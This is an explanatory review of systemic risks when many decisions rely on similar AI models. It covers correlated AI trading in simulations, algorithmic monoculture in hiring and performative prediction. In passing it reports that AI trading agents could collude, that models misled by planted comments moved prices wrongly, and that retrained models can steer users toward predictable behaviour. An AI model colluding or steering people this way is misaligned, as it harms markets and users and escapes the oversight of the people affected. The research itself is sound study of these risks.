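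When models made up the whole market, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously. But beating random traders is a low standard, and the simulation included no human professionals for comparison.

In another version, every model read eight comments each round, all claiming that the estimate of the stock's value was 25–30% too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. The average gap grew with the models' share of the market, reaching five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. Sonnet's trades moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time. When the eight comments were ordinary, mixed market chatter, all three models got the direction right every time.

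This result is weaker evidence about correlation than it first appears, because a trader who believed the comments would value a stock worth 120 somewhere in the 80s or 90s, and people who read nothing else might make the same mistake. But the experiment does show that the price can be badly wrong when nobody in a market has a different source. This can happen even though a reviewer who saw one of these orders next to the eight comments could reasonably pass it.

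### A simulation of AI wealth advisers

Kohli, an independent researcher, built a larger simulation to study what would happen if AI agents managed money for millions of clients. It has 20 stocks, with returns drawn from those of large American companies between 1990 and 2022. Each client's agent assesses every stock, proposes a portfolio, checks the risk daily and trades immediately.

Half of the agents follow a volatility target, which reduces stock holdings when recent price swings grow too large. Three in ten follow a drawdown rule, which halves stock holdings once a client's portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak. Either rule is sensible protection for a client, and some clients have both.

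Kohli first calculates how many independent investors the agents' views are worth. For a very large number of clients, the effective number is

1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

Here h is the share of the variation in views that comes from clients' own circumstances, ρ is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all providers, and H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares. Kohli sets h at 0.4 and takes ρ = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues. H is 0.66, based on a survey of chatbot use in which one provider has 80.5% of the market. The result is about 2.0. Dividing the clients equally among a very large number of providers would raise it only to 3.5.

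The figure of 2.0 depends heavily on h, which is an assumption. The effective number would be 1.5 if h were 0.2 and about 12 if h were 0.9. The provider's exact market share matters little by comparison. Using Momentic's estimate of 56.6% for ChatGPT would raise the effective number only to about 2.4.

### What drives the selling

Kohli's main measure, called tail loss here, is a five-day market fall caused by the agents' own trading, large enough that only 1% of five-day periods are worse. Tail loss was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%.

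In the simulation, a more concentrated AI industry did not produce larger falls, even with only two effective investors. Agents that all rate one stock highly sell others to buy it, which moves money within the market and causes crowding like that of 2007. A market-wide fall requires many clients to move from stocks to cash at once. The automatic rules cause this because they all react to the same jump in volatility or the same losses.

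The agents' speed also increased the tail loss. Kohli compared them with a traditional automated adviser that had identical views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. The agents' tail loss was 1.5 to 1.9 times the adviser's, although the estimate at a 5% market share, 1.82, has a margin of error of ±0.79.

Concentration did matter when only one provider's models were wrong. Kohli made one provider's models too pessimistic for five days. Prices fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of the agents, but by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. When Kohli gave every provider's models the same pessimistic shock, prices fell by about 1.2% to 1.3% however the market was divided.

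The finding that concentration is harmless to the wider market depends on what the agents' views are about. In the ordinary runs, they mostly compare stocks with one another. If leading models all predicted a recession at the same time, that shared prediction would be a reason to sell everything.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The 2020 fall was 39.7% without the agents and about 8.6 percentage points deeper with them. The agents did not deepen the much slower fall of 2008, because they sold early and started buying again before the market reached its lowest point.

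### What reduced the losses

The most effective changes in the simulation made the automatic rules less synchronized.

| Change | Effect on tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | about 0% |
| Much more personal views (h = 0.8) | +6% |
| Heavy random noise in agents' views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Limit on agents' daily trading in a rush | −35% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% |
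| The last three together | −63% |

Random noise backfired because it made agents trade constantly, which cost clients the equivalent of about 2.3% a year. Combining the last three changes had no measurable cost to clients. It still produced reductions of between 59% and 70% when Kohli varied 14 of the assumptions one at a time.

Varying the settings keeps clients from all selling on the same afternoon while still giving each one a reasonable rule. One client's rule might be to cut holdings after a 13% loss and another's after a 17% loss, and either threshold is fine for either client.

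Kohli then used 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen settings to test which statistics could help a regulator anticipate tail losses. Kohli calculated each statistic from the first half of an economy's history and used it to predict the tail loss in the second half. The best predictor was a fragility index built from market volatility, the effect of trades on prices and the day-to-day swings in the agents' combined net trading. In economies held back for testing, it explained 56% of the variation in losses, compared with 23% for the agents' share of the market and 12% for the correlation of their views. Provider concentration, the easiest of these to look up, was a slightly worse predictor than guessing the average loss every time.

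The test favored the index because Kohli derived it from the same account of price movements that all 240 economies follow. How well the index would do in a real market is unknown.

### How far to trust the model

Kohli's results come from one researcher's simulation, and some follow closely from its assumptions. Its agents follow sets of rules and don't use language models. Kohli took the correlation between providers from Ross and colleagues, so the figure of 2.0 does not independently confirm their floor.

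The simulation assumes that the price drop caused by selling grows with the square root of the amount sold, which fits a lot of trading data and prevents runaway spirals. When Kohli instead made the drop proportional to the amount sold and gave every agent the automatic rules, the tail loss rose from 3.1% to 10.5% as the agents' market share went from 5% to 20%.

Other investors appear only through this formula. Real investors might notice that AI agents had pushed prices too low and buy, which would limit the fall. They might also learn to predict when the agents will sell and sell before them, which would deepen the fall.

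### Evidence against herding

The best-known contrary result comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee. They had language models repeat a classic laboratory experiment in which participants trade in turn, and each one sees a private clue to an asset's value as well as the earlier trades. Participants herd when they disregard their own clue and follow the others. The models relied more on their own clues than people had, so they herded less, though instructions to maximize profit could induce them to follow others.

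This result is reassuring about traders copying one another, which may cause many bubbles. It is weaker evidence about traders who rely on the same source, because the experiment gave each trader a separate clue. A million investors who consult one assistant may all get the same clue, and they will then trade alike even if they ignore one another.

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason to doubt that language models must act alike. It compares language models with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. The Q-learning algorithms coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run. The language models were less prone to runs, and their behavior was varied and hard to predict. Whether models act alike therefore seems to depend on the task, and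 a result from one simulated market may not carry over to another.

By contrast, a study that Kohli cites (Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that when forecasting stock returns, language models extrapolate from recent returns about three times as strongly as people do. Investors who acted on such forecasts would tend to buy after prices had risen and sell after they had fallen, even without copying anyone.

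### Evidence from real trading

The clearest real case involves human advice. The Chilean firm Felices y Forrados told its subscribers when to move their pension savings between stock and bond funds. *Destabilizing Financial Advice* (Zhi Da and colleagues, 2018) found that so many people followed the recommendations that the transfers moved prices in Chile's financial markets. Pension funds responded by keeping more money in cash-like assets, which affected savers who had never subscribed.

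Nobody has yet documented an equivalent for AI. Kohli notes that data on trading by AI wealth agents do not yet exist at scale, but cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that stock trading volume dropped during ChatGPT outages. This suggests some investors were relying on it to trade, but the drop doesn't show whether they would have bought or sold the same stocks.

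This evidence makes correlated AI trading a plausible risk, though nobody has observed it in a real market. The Chilean case shows that prices can move when many people follow the same advice, and the model experiments give some reason to expect AI to produce such advice. It is still unclear how much money moves on AI advice, and how quickly.

### What regulators say

Regulators have warned about correlated trading for several years, usually alongside other concerns. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, published a report on AI in 2024. Altiorem's *The financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* lists the report's key risks as dependence on outside providers, market correlations and cyberattacks.

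Leitner, Singh and colleagues at the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote in *The rise of artificial intelligence* (2024) that widespread adoption of AI might increase herding and market correlation. The foreword to the ECB's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* emphasizes cyber threats and "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". A special feature in the same review found that financial firms could face shared risks even when they used AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The feature recommended closer supervision of the most important providers, better information about how firms use AI, and updated safeguards for markets.

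Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025) rank the widespread use of similar models third among the features of AI that could worsen financial risks, after the difficulty of monitoring AI and the small number of providers.

The Bank of England has spoken most directly about AI agents that trade. Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said in June 2026 that such agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison and that new regulation might be necessary, according to Constantin's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports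 that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, has also warned that trading agents could collude.

Day-to-day supervision seems to focus on other dangers. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that American regulators are asking banks whether they use Chinese models, whether they use AI agents in cyber defense and whether they can control autonomous systems. A bank could answer all of these questions well and still use the same trading rules as its competitors.

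The Bank of England is also exploring "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Such a switch acts only after the selling has started. When it was the only safeguard, Kohli's limit on daily trading, a milder version of the same idea, took effect on 14.6% of days. That fell to 0.7% when the agents also had varied settings and spread out their trades.

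## What happens when one model judges people everywhere?

If many employers score job applicants with the same model, they may all reject the same people. This is a risk of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one model or on models that share components. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin a region that grows only one crop.

Each rejection may be defensible. An employer with thousands of applications has to reject most of them, and a reviewer who saw one middling score would have no reason to object. But employers don't see one another's decisions, so none of them can tell that an applicant has failed everywhere.

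### How a better algorithm can produce worse hires

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that two firms can both switch to a more accurate algorithm and end up with worse employees. In their model, each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. The firms then hire one person each, in random order, choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available.

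Suppose there are three candidates, two strong and one weak. The table shows how often each method puts the weak candidate in each position.

| Method | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own evaluator | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The shared algorithm | 0% | 55% | 45% |

The algorithm is clearly better, and a firm hiring alone with it would never get the weak candidate. But if both firms use it, the second firm has to take whoever the algorithm ranked second, so the weak candidate gets a job 55% of the time.

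If both firms use their own evaluators, the first firm hires the weak candidate 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the second firm chooses between the weak candidate and the remaining strong one, and it picks the weak one 40% of the time. The weak candidate therefore gets a job in 20% + 80% × 40% = 52% of cases.

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither used it. When both use it, each has a 27.5% risk of hiring the weak candidate, and a firm that went back to its own evaluator would raise its risk to 30%. When neither uses it, each has a 26% risk, and a firm that adopted it alone would cut its risk to 11%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

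They prove that the trap exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking.

The losses in their examples are small. With three candidates and errors that follow a bell curve, the total value of the hires can fall by about 4%. In a case with three firms, each firm's average hire is worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. For some patterns of error, sharing an algorithm has no effect or even helps, and an accurate enough algorithm improves everyone's hiring. The result shows that testing an algorithm at one firm can't prove it is good for all of them, but it gives little reason to expect a large drop in quality.

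### Measuring failure everywhere

Kleinberg and Raghavan studied losses to employers. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned to the applicants. They introduced the term outcome homogenization for cases in which the same people or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. Their measure is

(observed rate of failure everywhere) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

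where f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k decision-makers. A failure can be a rejection or, if there is a right answer, an error. The product is the null, the rate to expect if the decisions were independent, so a ratio above 1 means that failures fall on the same people more often than chance would produce.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) includes an example with ten good candidates and three companies, each of which wrongly rejects two of them. If all three reject the same two, 20% of the candidates are rejected everywhere. The expected rate if the companies' errors were independent is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the ratio of observed to expected is 25. If each company rejects a different two, nobody is rejected everywhere and the ratio is 0, although each company's error rate is still 20%.

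In their 2022 experiments, Bommasani and colleagues trained models to predict things like credit risk and health insurance coverage. They measured how often all the models failed the same person, divided by how often that would happen if the models' errors were independent. This ratio was generally higher for models trained on the same records than for models trained on separate records from the same source, although their error rates were nearly identical. It was also higher when measured across individuals than across racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss these shared failures.

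Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch had a higher ratio than models built on a shared foundation model, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

Toups and colleagues applied the idea to commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with three systems for each task. On all 11 datasets, the three systems failed together more often than independence would predict. Their published error rates give these ratios for four of the datasets:

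| Dataset | Expected to fail everywhere | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (facial expressions) | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4.0 |
| DIGIT (spoken commands) | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
| YELP (tone of reviews) | 0.23% | 2.1% | 9 |
| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 |

The ratio can mislead when it is reported without the observed rate. FLUENT has by far the highest ratio because three accurate systems would almost never fail on the same recording by chance, but all three failed on only 1% of its recordings.

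Better models did little to help the people whom every system failed. When one system improved, only about 10% of the errors it corrected were on cases that both of the others got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. On one set of reviews, Amazon's system fixed 78 failures that it had shared with both rivals and created 78 new ones.

Some cases are hard for everybody, so shared failures can easily exceed the rate expected if judges failed independently. Toups and colleagues calculate that difficulty alone could explain their results if about a quarter of the examples were about 3.5 times as hard as average, which they consider extreme. Human judges also fail on the same cases. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' outcomes were more homogeneous than those of two models, but only the models' shared failures were concentrated on dark skin.

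### Shared mistakes among language models

Employers who choose different language models may still get similar judgments. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The 33% baseline is low because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models that made their errors independently would agree more often than that.

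Models from the same company made more similar errors. As with the trading models, more capable ones were also more alike, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

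That figure doesn't measure how many applicants the models treated wrongly. All the firms in a simulated market were filling the same job, so 20 perfect judges would have agreed on the top quarter and left the other 75% without an interview. An exclusion rate combines shared mistakes with correct agreement about who is qualified, and only an independent measure of quality can separate them.

### Evidence from real applications

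The best evidence from actual hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses records from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants by how they play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

Among people who applied to ten positions, the pymetrics models rejected 4% from all ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If the ten decisions were independent and each had that rejection rate, only about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected from all ten. This comparison is rough because rejection rates differ between positions and some applicants may choose ten jobs that all suit them badly.

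The researchers could partly test that second explanation by running every applicant through every model. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. But applicants would have had to send 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

This is partly because 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company. Pymetrics also reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so even different models often scored the same results.

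For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. The pattern of rejections closely matched what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. The contrast is weaker than it seems, because the earlier study used invented applicants. Researchers usually give such applicants similar qualifications, which removes one of the main reasons for firms to agree.

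The same records show how pooling data can hide a disparity. Across all positions, the models recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white applicants. American regulators may investigate when this ratio is below 80%. Among the individual positions with enough data, 10.6% had a ratio below 80% for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin.

### The objection from exclusion

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made the best-known moral case against monoculture in "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022). They objected to systemic exclusion, in which one algorithm's decisions shut a person out of a whole field of opportunity. They consider this unfair to the person even if the algorithm is accurate overall.

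*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar, Creel and colleagues, 2023) develops the point with an imaginary society in which warriors get all the wealth and respect, and a single test at age sixteen decides who becomes one. A fairer test would not help a child whose talents it doesn't measure. That child needs other tests and other ways to succeed.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture doesn't leave more people without jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether the firms share one ranking or use 90 different ones. Even with a shared ranking, rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by the next. The runner-up at the first firm is the top remaining candidate at the second, because the winner has already taken a job.

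If every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed mark, the number hired would differ, since more algorithms would give each applicant more chances to pass. But firms would then have to create extra jobs whenever more people passed.

The argument builds on a model in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023). Each firm makes offers to everyone whose score is above a cutoff, applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoffs settle at the level that fills every place. Under monoculture, all firms use the same score for an applicant, who therefore gets offers from every firm or from none. With separate algorithms, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff, but the cutoff is higher than under monoculture because everyone gets many tries.

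Firms that share one algorithm (a monoculture) fill the same number of places as firms with separate algorithms, but with different people. If very large errors are rare, a strong applicant's best score out of many will almost always beat a weak applicant's best score, so firms with separate algorithms hire better people. Under monoculture, some strong applicants miss out because of one unlucky score, but everyone who gets an offer can choose their favorite firm.

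Monoculture also reduces the advantage of people who can apply to many jobs. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same language model.

Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm can be an ensemble, which combines the scores of many separate algorithms. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ensemble chose the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. The ensemble did best because every decision used all the available information.

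### Which of the critics' points survive

Hedden and Raghavan are right that monoculture doesn't necessarily increase the number of people without work. The pymetrics findings don't contradict this, because they only cover who passes a screening stage, and somebody else presumably got each job. Several narrower criticisms of monoculture still hold.

Most importantly, monoculture in Peng and Garg's model is more likely than separate algorithms to exclude people whom fully informed firms would have hired. An ensemble that combines many judgments could prevent this, but Hedden and Raghavan concede that it may be impractical because it could require collecting the opinions of every firm's hiring managers. An ensemble of language models that make the same mistakes would also add little, and the case for separate algorithms is likewise weaker if they are all language models.

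Exclusion may also last longer under monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan counter that any decent algorithm would respond to new credentials and job performance, so the same people need not lose every year. But a company that stores one set of game results for 330 days gives applicants little chance to improve during that time. Even those who eventually find work may have had to send many more applications.

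The argument about fixed places doesn't apply everywhere. If every speech recognition system misunderstands the same person, nobody else gains a place. Hedden and Raghavan treat lending like hiring, arguing that lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. That comparison seems less secure, because a lender whose model finds fewer applicants likely to repay can lend less.

Hedden and Raghavan think the loss of learning is perhaps the most compelling objection. Suppose everyone picks whichever option has the best record so far. If all users share one record, a good option that starts with bad luck may never be tried again, whereas if they keep separate records, it is more likely that someone will keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, the shared system is more likely to misidentify the best option.

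This problem is limited in hiring because firms can't all employ the same favorite candidate and have to try others. In simulations of repeated hiring, separate algorithms still did better than an ordinary shared one, though an ensemble chose better people than either. Many real platforms also deliberately try options they are uncertain about.

### How far a market corrects itself

Most of these models leave out how prices and reputations change in response to decisions. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) included both in a simulated freight market, where AI agents judged trucking companies instead of people. Every day for 30 days, 50 agents each ranked three of the 20 companies for a load. If an agent's first choice was full, the load went to its second, or to its third if the second was also full. Companies raised their prices when demand exceeded their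 capacity, and customers' ratings accumulated.

On the first day, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices. When agents based on GPT, Claude and Gemini faced the same set of carriers, all three groups had the same favorite. By the end of the month, the top three's share had fallen to 42%, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random.

The favorite lost its lead mainly because of capacity limits. When the researchers made prices adjust more slowly, the favorite lost its lead more slowly but ended up with about the same share. Full carriers turned loads away, which gave newcomers business and a chance to earn ratings. One reliable carrier began with a rating of 0.25 from four early reviews, carried 81 loads and finished at 0.84.

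The correction was incomplete, and the average price rose by about 80% while the benefit to shippers halved. Showing agents how much capacity each carrier had left worked much better because it prevented them from crowding onto the favorite. It reduced the top three's final share from 46% in the comparison runs to 29% and roughly doubled the benefit to shippers. Dividing the agents among three AI companies had no clear effect, though with only five runs the study could have missed a modest one.

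The initial crowding is probably close to a worst case, because all the agents used the same instructions apart from their stated priorities. The carriers' reliability also had no effect on whether loads arrived, so the simulation can't show whether the market ended up favoring the right companies.

Hiring has a similar capacity limit. A person who takes one job is no longer available for the next, which gives overlooked applicants some of the chances that the overlooked carriers had. A credit check with a fixed passing score has no such limit, so lenders who share a model can keep rejecting the same person indefinitely.

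## What happens when advice changes what it predicts?

In the freight simulation, each day's choices changed the prices and ratings that the agents saw the next day. A forecast can similarly change what it predicts. If an assistant tells people that a clinic has a long wait, some of them stay home and the wait gets shorter. The developer then evaluates and retrains the model on data that the model's own forecasts have changed.

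Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem its standard mathematical form. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model. A model with parameters θ leads to a distribution D(θ), which describes the cases and outcomes that occur once people act on its predictions. The model's performative risk is its average loss ℓ, or error, on those data:

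PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the outcomes that test them.

### A clinic's waiting time

Suppose that each minute of forecast waiting time keeps enough people away to shorten the true wait by half a minute:

true wait = 60 − 0.5 × forecast

The developer retrains the model after each round, so the next forecast equals the last true wait. The table shows the results from a first forecast of 30 minutes when people react with a factor of 0.5, and when they react more strongly, with a factor of 1.2.

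| Round | Forecast (factor 0.5) | Forecast (factor 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 24.0 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 31.2 |
| 4 | 41.3 | 22.6 |
| 5 | 39.4 | 32.9 |
| 6 | 40.3 | 20.5 |

With the weaker reaction, the forecasts settle at 40 minutes, and a forecast of 40 minutes produces a 40-minute wait. With the stronger reaction, a forecast of about 27.3 minutes would also come true, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it. They swing above and below it, by a fifth more each round, until they alternate between zero and an hour.

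Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most the data can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and the smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For squared error in the clinic example, γ and β are equal, so the sensitivity has to be below 1, which is true for a factor of 0.5 but not for 1.2.

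A developer who suspects such a reaction doesn't have to keep retraining until the forecast settles. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that two rounds of retraining can be enough to calculate the stable forecast. In the right-hand column, the forecast first fell by 6 minutes and then rose by 7.2. The ratio of these changes, −1.2, is the strength of the reaction. Without any reaction, the wait would therefore be 24 + 1.2 × 30 = 60 minutes, and the forecast that will come true is 60/(1 + 1.2), or 27.3 minutes. The method fails if something else about the clinic changed between rounds.

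### Stable and optimal models

A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. In the clinic example, the stable model is also optimal because its forecast has no error. The two can differ when outcomes remain uncertain.

Suppose 70% of people would enjoy a film if an assistant forecast that 50% would, and each 10 points added to the forecast raises that share by one point. This is a version of a biased coin example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper. A forecast of 72.2% is stable because 72.2% of people then enjoy the film. But a forecast of 75% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.2000 compared with 0.2006), even though only 72.5% of people then enjoy the film. The exaggeration makes people's reactions a little more uniform, and so easier to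 predict.

A model can improve its score either by learning how people behave or by steering them toward behavior that is easier to predict, a distinction Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) make in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*. A company that keeps whichever model scores best in live trials could therefore steer its users without intending to.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can test for stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether the model changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know how people would respond to every alternative.

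### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data at that point never contradict the model. At the clinic, the forecast is 40 minutes and people wait 40 minutes. A reviewer who checks each answer against that day's wait will pass them all. But the wait is 40 minutes because some people stayed home, and the accuracy figures don't show whether they had colds or chest pain.

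van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a medical version. A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and then treats only the patients with the better outlook, whose tumors grow slowly. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping.

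A hypothetical example shows why the model still looks good. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and 45% of patients with fast-growing tumors survive six months with treatment, compared with 30% without it. Among patients with slow-growing tumors, 70% survive six months either way. Doctors often score such a model by the chance that it gives a random survivor a better forecast than a random patient who died, counting ties as half. This score rises from 0.63 before the hospital uses the model to 0.70 afterward, because fewer of the patients with bad forecasts now survive.

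The original model is now wrong about one group, predicting 45% survival when only 30% survive. Retraining corrects the forecast to 30% but leaves the treatment rule unchanged. The new model is stable and its percentages are exactly right, but among every 100 patients with fast-growing tumors, 15 who would have lived for six months under the old policy now die sooner.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the setting they analyze, a model whose percentages are right both before and after a hospital starts using it can't have changed any outcomes. Percentages that become less accurate after deployment may therefore be the only visible sign that the model changed outcomes, and routine retraining removes that sign. It also doesn't show whether the change was good. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, a rise in the score from 0.63 to 0.70 could have meant that the model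 was helping.

A forecast can also look wrong because it helped prevent the outcome it predicted. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) discusses American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the students graduate and the correct warning looks like a mistake. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes both this pattern and its opposite in hospitals. A warning that a patient will probably return can lead to care that prevents the return, while a forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment that might have prevented it.

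Kim and Perdomo use the term outcome performativity for cases where a prediction changes a person's outcome but not the characteristics used to make the prediction. For example, a student's past test scores stay the same whatever the model predicts. This restriction makes the problem easier, because the chance of each outcome depends only on the person and the prediction that person received. A developer with data in which people received predictions at random can learn these chances well enough to choose good predictions for many different goals. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a way to detect such effects by intervening. Outcome performativity does not cover crowding, such as when a patient's wait depends on the forecasts that everybody else received.

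### How far a provider can move people

The strength of these effects depends on who makes the prediction. One person's guess about the clinic's wait changes nothing, while a forecast that reaches half the town may empty the waiting room. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure a firm's ability to change people's behavior by

P = max over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

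Here z(u) is the current data about person u, such as hours spent watching videos, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. The investigator chooses which data to compare and how to measure the distance between them. Performative power is the largest average change the firm could cause with any of the actions under consideration.

Because it is a maximum, the measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a price-comparison site that depends on Google. In online experiments, consistently moving a result down the page diverted up to 66% of the traffic at the top position. Suppose that 80% of the site's visits come from Google, that 70% of those occur when the site is in the top two results, and that the average effect is only four-fifths of 66%. Google can then influence

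0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of the site's traffic.

The persuasion experiments give a similar bound for chat assistants. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to persuade people, the models moved people's agreement with a political statement by 8.3 points out of 100. If a tenth of a population had such conversations with one provider's assistant, the provider's performative power over the whole population would be at least 0.8 points. This is a measure of how much the provider could change opinions, not of whether it does so or whether the change would be harmful.

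In Hardt and colleagues' simple market model, a monopoly has the most power, and personalization increases it. Two firms with interchangeable services have none, because users can leave whichever one demands more of them. This result is less reassuring for AI assistants, because users have to notice that they are being steered before they can leave, and models from different companies often give the same answer. The model's measure of power also covers only one firm's actions at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of several firms whose models are biased in the same direction.

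### From classifiers to chat assistants

The basic definition easily extends to chat assistants, since it requires only that using a model changes the data. The shopping street that lost customers after an assistant called it declining fits this definition, even though the assistant never gave a number.

The convergence theorem is harder to apply because it requires strong convexity, which roughly means that the loss has the shape of a single bowl, and large neural networks don't satisfy this. Later work relaxes the condition by considering changes in predictions instead of parameters. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the basic theory also assumes that people always respond to a given model as if it were the first one they had seen. But if an assistant has twice sent someone to a crowded clinic, that person will probably trust its third suggestion less.

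A chat provider also rarely learns whether a user took its advice or how things turned out, whereas the developer in the clinic example observes every wait. Assistants that search the web can still create a loop without retraining, because their answers can draw on data that earlier answers helped to produce. The theory makes such loops plausible, but it doesn't show how strong they are or how often they occur.

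Even a provider that collected outcomes could misread them. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from existing users to make predictions about everyone. In the worst case, the people in the sample fulfill the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. For example, an assistant's regular users might go to a restaurant it calls popular, while everyone else starts to avoid it because of the queue.

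### Does retraining correct itself?

Hardt's 2026 paper gives the main reason for optimism about these loops. It argues that retraining moves predictions toward stable signals, the parts of an outcome that don't depend on the model. Suppose that clicks on a platform depend 90% on how highly the platform ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality. If the developer rescales the predictions to the same overall size after each round, the ranking eventually reflects quality rather than the early rankings, because quality affects clicks in the same direction every round. In this example, Hardt's measure of the remaining error falls by at least a tenth per round.

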